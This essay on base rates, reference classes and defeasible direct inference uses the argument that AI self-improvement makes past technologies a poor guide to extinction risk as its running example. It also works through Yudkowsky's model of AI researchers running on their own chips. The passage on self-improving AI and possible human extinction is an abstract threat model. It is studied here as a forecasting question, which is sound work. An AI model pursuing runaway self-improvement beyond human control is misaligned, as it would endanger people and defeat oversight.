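# Missing mechanisms as a reason to set aside a base rate

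## Base rates, reference classes and the argument from a missing mechanism

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of some kind. If four in ten restaurants in a town closed within three years, a forecaster would start by giving a new restaurant there roughly a 40% chance of doing the same. One way to reject a base rate is to argue that the new case contains a missing mechanism, a causal process that operated in none of the past cases. The best-known example concerns artificial intelligence. Some people argue that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity because no past technology has done so. Critics reply that earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI because none of them could improve itself or run as many copies of itself.

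Both the argument and the reply appear in published work. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* gives the base rate of human extinction as zero and concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects several arguments of this type, including Peter Bentley's view that AI will stay as controllable as "crops, cattle, and pets". The reply appears in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI debate each other for eight weeks in 2023. When the researchers asked for the other side's best arguments, one sceptic wrote that "AGI self-improvement is possible, which makes future capabilities hard to predict". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.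 At the end of the study, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse without recovery) at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%.

### The curriculum team

The standard illustration of a neglected base rate comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In 1976 he was working with a team on a curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) reports that after about a year, Kahneman asked all the members to write down how many months they still needed to complete a draft. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. Kahneman's *Beware the ‘inside view’* identifies the expert as Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's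 School of Education. Fox answered that about 40% of such teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. When asked, he could think of nothing that made this team better than the others, and he judged its resources to be slightly below average. The team let the matter drop, carried on, and finished about eight years later.

The earlier teams in this story are a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Forecasting from their record is the outside view, which leaves aside the details of the project and relies on cases "chosen to be similar in relevant respects". The forecasts on the slips of paper took the inside view, which starts from the details and causes of the case at hand. Here those were the chapters already written and the work still to do. Fox knew the record but did not use it for his own first estimate. *The outside view*,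 a chapter on decision making, describes this lapse as typical.

Fox could have cited a missing mechanism in answer to Kahneman's last question. If the team had a method of writing faster that no earlier team had, seven to ten years would have been the wrong forecast. But Kahneman and Lovallo also warn that decision makers have a strong tendency "to consider problems as unique" and to neglect the statistics of the past. People claim to be exceptions far more often than they are, so a forecaster has some reason to doubt such a claim even before examining it.

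Forecasting tournaments also support starting with the record. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results of the team that won a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters who had taken the team's training noted which of its principles they used in each forecast. Only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better accuracy. This finding applies only weakly to AI in the second half of the century, because the forecasters labelled their own reasoning and most questions concerned events less than a year away. Kokotajlo allows that the outside view may be useless for some questions about advanced AI, but notes that people have wrongly said the same about many political situations. Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team with Barbara Mellers, advises starting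 with the outside view and then adjusting it with the inside view. On that advice, a missing mechanism is a reason to adjust the base rate, possibly by a very large amount.

### What a record without disasters implies

A frequency of zero is not a probability of zero. Ten successful launches of a new rocket do not show that it cannot fail. To turn a clean record into a probability, a forecaster can first spread belief over the possible values of the unknown disaster rate, from 0 to 1, and then update on the record. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to do this. Beta(a, b) has the mean a/(a + b), and after k disasters in n cases the updated mean is

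(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The starting values a and b thus work like cases seen in advance, a of them disasters and b of them harmless. A common choice when a forecaster has no other information is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians call the Jeffreys prior. With no disasters, k is 0 and the estimate becomes

0.5 / (n + 1).

For 49 harmless technologies this is 0.5/50, or 1%.

That 1% depends heavily on the prior. Whenever a and b add up to 1, observing n harmless cases and no harmful ones divides the starting estimate by n + 1. After 49 harmless cases, someone who starts at 50%, as the Jeffreys prior does, ends at 1%, while someone who starts at 1% ends at 0.02%. Both have seen the same record, so their final estimates differ by a factor of fifty because their starting estimates did.

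| Harmless cases | Beta(0.5, 0.5), mean 50% | Beta(1, 1), every rate equally likely | Beta(0.01, 0.99), mean 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 49 | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.012% |

The number of cases is also open to dispute. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), applied the Jeffreys prior to historic inventions for which one could construct a story ending in something like extinction. Counting each invention separately gave a 0.61% chance of extinction within fifty years of a threatening invention, which corresponds to 81 cases. Grouping the inventions into distinct categories left nine cases and gave 5%. A third count used the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly call extinction risks to estimate how many past technologies would have looked as threatening. It came to about seven and gave 6.3%. Changing the definition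 of a case therefore changed the answer tenfold under the same prior. Freitas-Groff regards such figures as perhaps an upper bound, because they ignore everything else people know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

A record with no extinctions is better evidence against a high rate than for any particular low one. If each technology had a 9% chance of causing extinction, there would be only about a 1% chance that 49 of them caused none. With nine technologies, a 40% chance each would make the same record equally unlikely. Nobody would survive an extinction to record it, so every living observer finds a count of zero, whatever the true rate. The result also depends on the outcome in question. Freitas-Groff used the same history of inventions to estimate the chance that a major invention transforms the world as writing or the Industrial Revolution did,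 and got between 1.3% and 17.8%.

All these calculations depend on the assumption that the next technology is one more draw from the same collection, and adding harmless cases cannot establish that assumption. With 490 harmless cases instead of 49, the estimate falls to 0.1%, but if AI differs from all 490 in a way that matters for survival, the longer list is no better a guide than the shorter one.

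### The narrow meaning of "outside view"

In debates about AI the term "outside view" has come to cover much more than reference classes. Kokotajlo, who in 2019 had urged people to use the outside view far more, proposed two years later that they stop using the phrase altogether. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed the things people did in its name:

- forecasting from a reference class
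- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts, markets or common opinion
- distrusting an idea because it sounds strange
- citing a prior probability, sometimes one that rests on intuition alone

The term "inside view" had also broadened, to cover any model at all, subject expertise and deference to a trusted few. One well-known model of AI timelines was listed under both "inside view" and "outside view". Kokotajlo guessed from remembered conversations that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. His underlying complaint is easier to check than that figure. Studies had shown that reference classes improve forecasts, but people were treating hunches and distrust of strange ideas as if the same studies supported them.

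Some later reviewers of the essay disagreed. One found the broad distinction useful in practice and thought a ban too strong. Another thought the two lists did differ, because one contains ways of reasoning from patterns and the other ways of reasoning from mechanisms. That may well be right, but the argument from a missing mechanism needs the narrow sense. The objection is that the past cases lacked something, and a survey of experts or a feeling of strangeness involves no past cases. "Outside view" therefore has its 1993 meaning here, forecasting from the record of similar cases, and "inside view" means forecasting from the details and causes of the case at hand.

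### The argument step by step

In general form, the argument from a base rate and the reply to it run as follows.

1. Among past cases of a certain kind, the outcome occurred with a certain frequency.
2. The new case is of that kind, so the frequency is a reasonable first estimate of the outcome's probability in the new case.
3. A certain mechanism operated in none of the past cases.
4. The mechanism operates, or will operate, in the new case.
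5. The mechanism affects whether the outcome occurs.
6. Therefore the frequency is no longer a reasonable estimate for the new case.

In the AI version, the past cases are earlier technologies, the outcome is human extinction, and the mechanism is self-improvement or copying. The conclusion concerns only the old estimate, so a person could accept all six steps and still think extinction unlikely on other grounds. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the rules of direct inference, which is reasoning from the frequency of an outcome in a class to its probability for one member of that class.

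Anyone who cites the mechanism must defend three premises, which affects how the debate about AI sounds. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, pointed out that sceptics can rely on the fact that nothing of the sort has ever happened, while people who expect a break with the past must present a model that explains it. The commenter therefore put the burden of proof on those who expect the break. That seems fair, provided the sceptic has already defended the choice of earlier technologies as the reference class. The worried participants in the study preferred to start from what happened to other animals when humans arrived.

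Three questions test the reply, one for each of its premises:

1. Is the mechanism absent from the past cases?
2. Is it present in the new one?
3. Does it affect the outcome being forecast?

A reply can pass two of these tests and fail the third. One of Kahneman's colleagues might have objected that their team had professional expertise in the logic of forecasting and that earlier curriculum teams had lacked it. The first claim was certainly true, and the second probably was. But knowing how forecasts go wrong does not get a textbook written, and the team took eight years, which was within the range Fox had given.

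For AI, the answer to the first question depends on how precisely one describes the mechanism. Computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, so anyone who cites self-copying as the mechanism has to say what an AI system would add.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) addresses the second question. The paper traces the case for extinction risk to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could redesign itself better than they could, starting a loop of accelerating improvement. It then objects that no AI architecture has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement of this kind. Even if that was true of every system up to December 2025, the forecast is about systems not yet built, so the objection needs some reason to think that those will lack the loop too.

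Disputes about AI often pass over the third question. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics and the worried participants gave almost the same probability, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. One of the sceptics' reasons was that killing every human being is hard, even for an AI that manages to kill a great many. To answer them, someone who shows that AI will improve itself must also explain how the improvement makes extinction more likely.

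## When a difference between the case and the class defeats the rate

Every case belongs to many classes, and the rate often differs between them. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, gives the example of a neighbour's dog called Flint. Flint is a dog, a small dog, a dachshund and a brown dog, and fleas may be more common in some of these groups than in others. A forecaster who knows several of the rates has several candidate probabilities that Flint has fleas. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The usual answer is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, so someone with good figures for both dogs and dachshunds should use those for dachshunds. John Venn had most of this answer by 1866, and Hans Reichenbach gave it its classic form in 1949.

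That advice does not help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, adapt a definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek that reserves the name "reference class problem" for this situation. Suppose that 60% of the people in a building's south-facing flats own a car, and 40% of those on its third floor. Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor, and nobody has counted the car owners among people like him. Reichenbach would have withheld judgement until somebody did. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, instead combines the two rates, r₁ and r₂, by the formula

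r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)),

which gives Robert a 50% chance of owning a car. That seems reasonable here, where one fact about him points up as far as the other points down. It is less convincing if 20% of the whole building own cars and 40% of each of the two groups do. Each fact about Robert then doubles the rate, yet the formula gives him 31%, less than either group alone. Combining two rates takes an assumption about how the classes interact, and the rates do not supply one.

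### Why statistics cannot settle a single case

Narrowing the class also leaves less data for estimating the rate. Roth and Tolbert imagine an insurer who wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If the insurer counts only people identical to Alice in every way, the class is empty. The insurer therefore has to include people who differ from her, and the death rate depends on which differences the insurer allows. A theory of what causes death can guide that choice, but the theory also needs testing against data, and several theories may predict equally well.

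The difficulty shrinks when there are many forecasts to check. If two models give clearly different risks for a large share of customers, an analyst can split those customers into two groups by which model gives the higher figure. At least one group is large enough to study. Within it, the two models' average forecasts are far apart, so at least one must be far from the actual death rate. The analyst corrects the model that failed and repeats the process. Roth and Tolbert explain that the two models soon agree about nearly everyone. In their illustration, agreement to within five percentage points on 95% of cases takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 records.

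A question about one event, such as whether AI will cause human extinction, has a single outcome and allows no such check.

### Direct inference and subset defeat

Thorn states Reichenbach's approach as two principles. Write freq(T | R) for the share of a class R that has the feature T. The first principle is direct inference:

If freq(T | R) = u, and c belongs to R, there is reason to give c a probability u of having T.

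This reason is defeasible, which means that further information can cancel it even though both premises remain true. The second principle, subset defeat, describes one way in which that happens:

The reason fails if c also belongs to a class R′ inside R, and the forecaster knows that freq(T | R′) differs from u.

Suppose that 40% of dogs and 70% of dachshunds live for at least twelve years. Flint is a dog, which is a reason to give him a 40% chance of reaching twelve. But he is also a dachshund, so 70% is the better estimate.

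Without some restriction, though, the second principle would make the first useless. The class made up of Flint and every dachshund that dies before the age of twelve is narrower than the class of all dachshunds. If there are 100 dachshunds, 30 of them die early. Flint is the only member of the narrower class who could reach twelve, so the proportion that does is either zero or one in 31. Reichenbach's advice would then put Flint's chance of reaching twelve at about 3% at most.

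The philosopher Henry Kyburg noticed this trick in 1961, and such classes are now called gerrymandered. Most later theories excluded them by requiring properties fit to generalise from, but didn't explain how to recognise such properties. Thorn gives a more specific explanation. Nobody can work out the rate for this class without treating Flint separately from its other members, whereas direct inference assumes that nothing relevant sets him apart from them.

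The same trick can make AI look either safe or dangerous. Grouping AI with every technology that never killed anyone gives a disaster rate near zero, and grouping it with every event that destroyed a species gives a rate near one. Whoever builds either class picks the other members by their outcomes and then adds AI by name. "Technologies that improve themselves" is a more defensible class because one can decide what belongs to it without knowing the outcomes.

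*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, warns that people can manipulate statistics if no principle favours some classes over others. It proposes choosing between classes with the methods statisticians use to choose between models. Those methods depend on how well rival groupings fit the recorded cases, so they cannot assess a group with no recorded cases.

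### A narrower class with no past members

A missing mechanism defines a narrower class with no known rate. Technologies that improve themselves form a class within the class of all technologies. If the argument is right, AI will belong to it, and by hypothesis no past technology did. The share of disasters among its past members is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Subset defeat requires the narrower class to have a known rate that differs from the wider class's rate, so it does not apply here. Someone who says only that self-improvement puts AI in a different reference class has not yet given a reason to drop the 1% that a forecaster might draw from 49 harmless technologies.

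Under Kyburg's rule, a narrower class does not displace a broader one if the broader class's range of possible rates fits inside the narrower class's range. Thorn illustrates this with university graduates. Suppose that 25% of Californians have a degree, and that the share among southern Californians is known only to be between 10% and 40%. Since 25% falls inside that range, it still applies to a person from southern California. A wholly unknown rate has the range [0, 1], which contains every possible rate. So under this rule, a class about which nothing is known never displaces a class with a record, and the 1% rate still applies.

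There is a good reason for such a rule. The narrowest class that contains Flint contains only Flint, and the rate in it is either 0 or 1. If ignorance about a narrower class were enough to defeat a rate, classes like this one would defeat every base rate for every individual. Thorn's paper on Reichenbach's problem likewise keeps the broad rate where a forecaster has no informative figures for the narrower class. A sceptic about AI risk can fairly appeal to this, and point out that nobody has mortality figures for brown dachshunds born on a Tuesday either, yet the 70% still applies to them.

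### The urn counterexample

Kyburg's rule goes wrong when a forecaster knows something about the narrower class but not its rate. In Thorn's counterexample, 51% of all the balls in urns made by a company called ACME are red. One ball is in an ACME urn that holds exactly 100 balls. With no further information, the chance that this ball is red is 51%.

Now someone inspects the urn under a light that shows only which balls are white, and counts 49 white ones. At most 51 of the balls can be red, so the range for this urn runs from 0 to 51%. The general figure of 51% is still within the range, at its upper edge, and Kyburg's rule leaves it in place. But 51% is now right only if every ball that is not white is certain to be red. Any chance that one is blue or green lowers the figure.

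The inspection showed that the urn could no longer be treated as just any hundred balls from ACME's stock, though it did not reveal the share of red balls. Thorn bases a test on that difference. The test compares the narrower class with an arbitrary group of the same size, known only to come from the broader class. If one would hold different beliefs about the rates in the two, the narrower class is exceptional and the broad rate no longer applies to its members. An uninspected urn is not exceptional in this sense, and neither is the class containing only Flint.

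That two figures are compatible is therefore not enough reason to keep both. Thorn makes the same point with two classes, one inside the other. The rate for one is between 0 and 0.6, and the rate for the other is between 0.6 and 1. The two ranges are compatible, but a forecaster who applied both to the same case would have to give it a probability of exactly 0.6, which no evidence supports.

Under Thorn's test, knowing that AI will improve itself defeats the 1% base rate only if it changes what one should believe about how often self-improving technologies cause extinction. The fact that no earlier technology improved itself does not change that belief on its own, but a reason to think that self-improvement makes a system harder to stop would. The urn example therefore helps critics of the base rate once they can at least partly answer whether the mechanism affects the outcome.

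Defeating the old figure does not provide a new one, because the right figure for the urn depends on how many of the other 51 balls are red, and the light did not show that. If half of them are red, the right figure is 25.5%.

### Undercutting the inference

The urn is one instance of a more general kind of defeat. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes rebutting a conclusion, which gives a reason to think it false, from undercutting it, which weakens the support for it. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, whom everyone regards as reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert's word no longer counts as a reason to believe that not all swans are white, but Simon has given no reason to think that they all are, and Herbert may have been right by accident.

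The argument from a missing mechanism undercuts the inference from earlier technologies to AI in the same way. *Self-Defeating Arguments* describes subset defeat as the simplest way to undercut an inference from a statistic, but other ways need no second statistic. According to Thorn, direct inference assumes that the case is no more and no less likely to have the feature than a randomly drawn member of the class. That assumption fails if Flint's owner collected him from the intensive care ward of an animal hospital, even if nobody has recorded how long such dachshunds live.

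A further argument can also reverse an undercut. If it turns out that Flint was in the ward only because the hospital had run out of kennels, the 70% applies again, even without new data on dachshunds. Similarly, a sceptic who showed that self-improvement has no bearing on human survival would restore the 1%.

Whether a base rate applies to a case depends largely on what the members of the class have in common. Thorn discusses an example, adapted from Pollock, about a sea tortoise called Herman. At least 90% of birds can fly, and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. So at least nine in eleven (about 82%) of the creatures that are either birds or sea tortoises can fly, even if no sea tortoise can. A person who knew nothing about sea tortoises could use this to give Herman at least a nine in eleven chance of flying. The rate for the combined class is correct, but it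 comes entirely from the birds.

A naturalist who knows only that the kiwi is a bird could reasonably think it can probably fly, but would be wrong. Birds resemble one another in the features that make flight possible, so the known birds are inconclusive evidence about whether an unfamiliar bird can fly, and no evidence about whether a tortoise can.

People who reject the base rate for AI think AI stands to earlier technologies roughly as Herman does to birds, while people who accept it think AI is more like the kiwi. We can't settle this by arithmetic. In a class of 49 harmless technologies plus AI, the disaster rate cannot exceed 2% whatever AI does, so that ceiling is as uninformative about AI as the 82% is about Herman. Yet the failure rate for ten successful rocket launches plus an eleventh has the same kind of ceiling, and the first ten launches are clearly evidence about the next.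 So we can't reject a base rate just because it comes from other cases. Whether it applies to a new case depends on whether the earlier cases turned out well for reasons that still hold.

### Homogeneous classes and evidence about mechanisms

The philosopher Wesley Salmon made that question more exact by requiring a reference class to be homogeneous for the outcome, meaning that no further division of the class changes the rate. Papineau (1985), in *Probabilities and Causes*, illustrates this with invented figures for penicillin. In his example, 90% of patients who take it for a streptococcal infection recover, but only 10% of those over 70 do. Age changes the recovery rate, so the patients who take penicillin are not homogeneous for recovery. A doctor can ignore hair colour, which does not affect the rate. For AI, the corresponding question is whether separating technologies that improve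 themselves from those that do not would change the rate of extinction.

Records cannot show whether dividing the class changes the rate when one side of the division has no members. If nobody over 70 had ever taken penicillin, no way of sorting the patient files would show a doctor that age mattered. Roth and Tolbert point out that even when both sides have members, no finite amount of data can verify Salmon's condition, because it covers every possible division.

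Philosophers of science and advocates of evidence-based medicine have both recommended using knowledge of how an outcome comes about to decide whether a trial's results apply to a new patient. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) found this approach much less reliable in medicine than its supporters suggest.

One case that Howick and colleagues discuss is very close to a missing mechanism. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it routinely. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have reduced liver function. Howick and colleagues think these two facts should have made doctors suspicious. Doctors didn't need a death rate for elderly patients to doubt that the trial results applied to them.

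Drugs for irregular heartbeats show that a plausible causal story can also mislead. Doctors believed that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths, and the drugs did suppress them. A trial then randomly assigned 1,827 patients to one of three such drugs or a placebo. The drugs were withdrawn after ten months because 4.5% of the patients on two of them had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on the placebo. The drugs had increased deaths through some other process that nobody suspected.

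A mechanism can also be real and make no difference to the outcome. In the laboratory, St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that help break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. But a clinical study suggested that it did not lower the levels of certain steroids in patients. Howick and colleagues presume that the body compensated.

The philosopher Daniel Steel identified a deeper difficulty, the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in the old cases and the new one, a person must already know how it works in the new one, which makes the old cases unnecessary. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the mechanism where the old and new cases are likely to differ, particularly late stages that any effect must pass through. Howick and colleagues reply that finding and comparing those stages already requires studies of the new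 case.

The circle makes it harder to justify applying a rate to a new case than to justify setting one aside. A doctor who knew about ageing livers could doubt the benoxaprofen trials without being able to say how many patients would die. Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms can help in this limited way, often by "sounding a bell of caution". Critics of the base rate for AI can likewise have good grounds for distrusting the 1% without being able to offer a precise replacement.

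In medicine, a mechanism sometimes leads to a usable new rate. Aspirin benefits patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery and may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had. Doctors have treated both kinds of patient, so each group has its own record and ordinary subset defeat applies. With AI, only technologies that lack the mechanism have a record, so any figure for technologies that have it must come from the causal argument or from some other class.

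### Disqualification comes in degrees

So far a base rate has either applied or failed to apply, but a forecaster is rarely certain which. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the mechanism makes no difference, in which case the old rate of 1% holds. There is a 30% chance that it does make a difference, and in that case the forecaster puts the rate at 20%. The forecast is then

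0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 0.7% + 6% = 6.7%.

More generally, let r be the rate from the record, q the probability that the mechanism makes a difference, and s the rate if it does. The forecast is

(1 − q) × r + q × s.

Thorn's theory allows such a figure. Following the computer scientist Fahiem Bacchus, Thorn bases direct inference on expected frequencies. An expected frequency is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. The 6.7% is the expected frequency of disaster among technologies that have the mechanism. The narrower class therefore has a number, but it depends on judgement because the class has no record.

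The estimate of r comes from the record and a prior. The argument from a missing mechanism affects q, which is the probability that all three of its premises are true. If someone is 90% sure that the mechanism is new, 80% sure that AI will have it if it is new, and 40% sure that it affects survival if both of those things are true, then q is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 29%. Doubt about the last premise can keep q low even when the first two are likely.

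A demonstration that AI can improve itself does not show whether the resulting risk, s, is 5% or 50%, and the forecast depends heavily on the difference. In the table, r stays at 1%.

| Chance that the mechanism matters (q) | Rate if it matters (s): 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| 70% | 3.8% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

All nine forecasts are consistent with the same 49 harmless technologies. A longer record hardly changes them. With 490 harmless technologies instead of 49, the forecast in the main example falls only from 6.7% to about 6.1%. A sceptic arguing for a lower forecast has to show that the mechanism probably does not matter, or that the risk is small even if it does.

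A mechanism that matters could also lower the rate, since an AI that improved itself might help people prevent disasters. Suppose the forecaster splits the 30% evenly, with a 15% chance that the rate is 20% and a 15% chance that it is zero. The forecast is then 3.7%, still well above the original 1%, because a rate of 1% can fall by at most one percentage point but can rise by many. Doubt about a very low base rate therefore tends to raise the forecast, even when nobody knows whether the mechanism raises or lowers the rate.

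This makes very low base rates easy to shift. Almost every case has some new feature, and a 2% chance that the feature raises the rate to 50% is enough to double a forecast of 1%.

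## Why a past regularity can fail when the process behind it changes

To decide whether a new feature deserves even that 2%, a forecaster needs some idea of what produced the record. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) explains why in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, using the example of a student who plans to finish a homework assignment eight days before the deadline. The student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. More than 150 other cases look much the same. The sensible forecast is one day early, whatever reasons the student gives for expecting a different result. The figures are invented, but they resemble the results of an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early and finished one day early.

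This forecast works because the new assignment is another draw "from the same barrel" as the old ones. The forecaster doesn't need to know why the student finishes late, since the causes probably differ no more this time than they did between past assignments.

Yudkowsky objects that people cite such experiments as authority for forecasts about AI. The experiments show that students should distrust their own plans, but not that a forecaster should ignore arguments about how a self-improving AI would work. Among those he criticized was the economist Robin Hanson, who had based a forecast on earlier jumps in economic growth. Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the real issue is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are.

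Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the outside view should work less well when the new case differs from the old cases more than they differ from one another. He thinks the forecaster can then only draw an analogy to the old cases.

The rule is hard to apply without saying which differences count. Steam engines, vaccines and nuclear weapons have very little in common, so if we simply count differences, AI may be no further from a vaccine than a vaccine is from a bomb. But people did all the work of improving each of the earlier technologies, so a class that varies in almost every other way can still be uniform in the one respect that is about to change.

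Hanson makes a related point in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of blog posts he and Yudkowsky exchanged in 2008. Someone packing a tool kit should compare a hammer with objects of similar weight and size, while someone decorating a wall should look at texture and colour. A mask might be a good comparison for the wall but a useless one for the tool kit. So only differences that affect the outcome count under Yudkowsky's rule, which is the subject of the third question.

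### The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s. The Phillips curve describes a pattern in economic records in which unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. It seemed to let governments accept higher inflation in return for lower unemployment. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why that option could disappear once a government tried to use it. The following example illustrates his argument with invented figures.

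1. Prices usually rise by 2% a year, and unemployment is about 6%. In occasional years inflation reaches 4%, and unemployment falls to 4%.
2. The central bank decides to allow 4% inflation every year in order to keep unemployment at 4%.
3. At first this works. Workers agreed their wages when they expected 2% inflation, so employers' prices rise faster than their wage bills, and they hire more people.
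4. Workers come to expect 4% inflation and ask for wages to match. Employers lose the advantage and stop the extra hiring.
5. Unemployment goes back to 6%, but inflation stays at 4%.

In Yudkowsky's account, the Phillips curve was based on data from a time when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations and the curve shifted. The old figures were all correct, and more data from the same period would not have helped much. Long-term expectations had been fairly steady, so the data could not show how much the curve depended on them. Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on things that a change of policy doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology and resources. Economists call these microfoundations.

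The same thing happens outside monetary policy. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Daniel Steel's book on extrapolation, repeats Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first both landowners and labourers gained. But landowners had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and they found that renting combine harvesters suited them better than hiring labourers. Labourers' wages suffered, as did the feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had used to secure workers for later seasons. Someone who had correctly measured how a good harvest affected labourers' pay before the project would have been wrong about their pay after it.

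Workers could always have changed their expectations, and landowners could always have preferred machines, but earlier conditions had given them little reason to. A mechanism that was possible all along can therefore be missing from a record because nothing had yet triggered it.

### Moore's law with researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky applies Lucas's argument to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at a steady interval. He takes the interval to be 18 months and assumes that computer speed doubles at the same rate. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a graph of the trend continued unchanged past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would provide what was needed to keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this treated the trend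 as the cause and the engineers as the effect. If engineers produce the trend, faster engineers should speed it up.

The record fits two descriptions equally well. Chips may double in speed with every 18 months on the calendar, or with every 18 months that engineers spend thinking and working. While all the engineers are human, the two amounts of time are the same, and no data about chips can separate them. They come apart if the researchers are themselves software running on the chips they design. The first doubling still takes 18 months. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next 18 months of work take nine months on the calendar, and the 18 after that take four and a half. The total is

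18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 36 months.

| Doublings completed | Speed of chips | Months elapsed with human researchers | Months elapsed with researchers on their own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 times | 36 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 times | 54 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 32 times | 90 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 180 | just under 36 |

An equation gives a smoother version. Let t be calendar time and x the subjective time that the researchers experience, measured in units that make the speed of chips e^x. For human researchers x equals t, so speed grows as e^t, an ordinary exponential curve. For researchers on their own chips, subjective time passes at the speed of the chips:

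dx/dt = e^x.

Rearranging gives e^(−x) dx = dt, and integrating gives e^(−x) = c − t, where c is a constant. The speed e^x is therefore

1/(c − t),

which becomes infinite when t reaches c. With the same starting speed, that happens after about 26 months instead of 36, because the equation gives the researchers every improvement at once and the simple sum makes them wait for each full doubling.

Yudkowsky claims only that progress would be faster than the old trend, and he does not accept either figure as a forecast. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, and he doubts the curve would have this shape even before reaching them. In the debate with Hanson he called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". It assumes, for example, that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips, and it leaves out better-designed minds, which he expects to matter more than faster ones.

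Yudkowsky supports this weaker claim with an extreme case. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and he argues that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than ours. At that speed, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. Engineers who thought that fast seem unlikely to still need 18 months to design the next chip, unless something other than thinking held them up.

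One objection is that engineers already use computers to design chips, so the trend includes the feedback. Yudkowsky replied that the strength of the feedback matters. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use computers from ten years earlier, or could use ones from ten years later, the doubling time would change by only a month or so. But researchers who ran on chips would work 64 times as fast if given chips six doublings ahead. Past cases with a weak form of a mechanism therefore provide little evidence of what a much stronger form would do.

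The direction of the change is easier to defend than its size. If half of the 18 months is spent thinking and half waiting for factories and equipment, faster minds can shorten only the thinking. Successive doublings take 18, 13.5 and 11.25 months, and the intervals approach nine months. If thinking takes all the time but each doubling needs half as much work again as the last, the intervals are 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and the endless series of intervals adds up to 72 months. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every one takes 18 months and the old trend continues.

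Kurzweil's reply seemed to suggest something like this last possibility. Yudkowsky answers that it would be a strange coincidence if chips became that much harder to improve just as AIs took over the research. He also notes that Intel's investment in research and factories grew exponentially, but more slowly than computing power. This is some evidence that each doubling of computing power took less than twice the work of the one before, although it comes from a period when the researchers were human.

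### Hanson's demand for tested concepts

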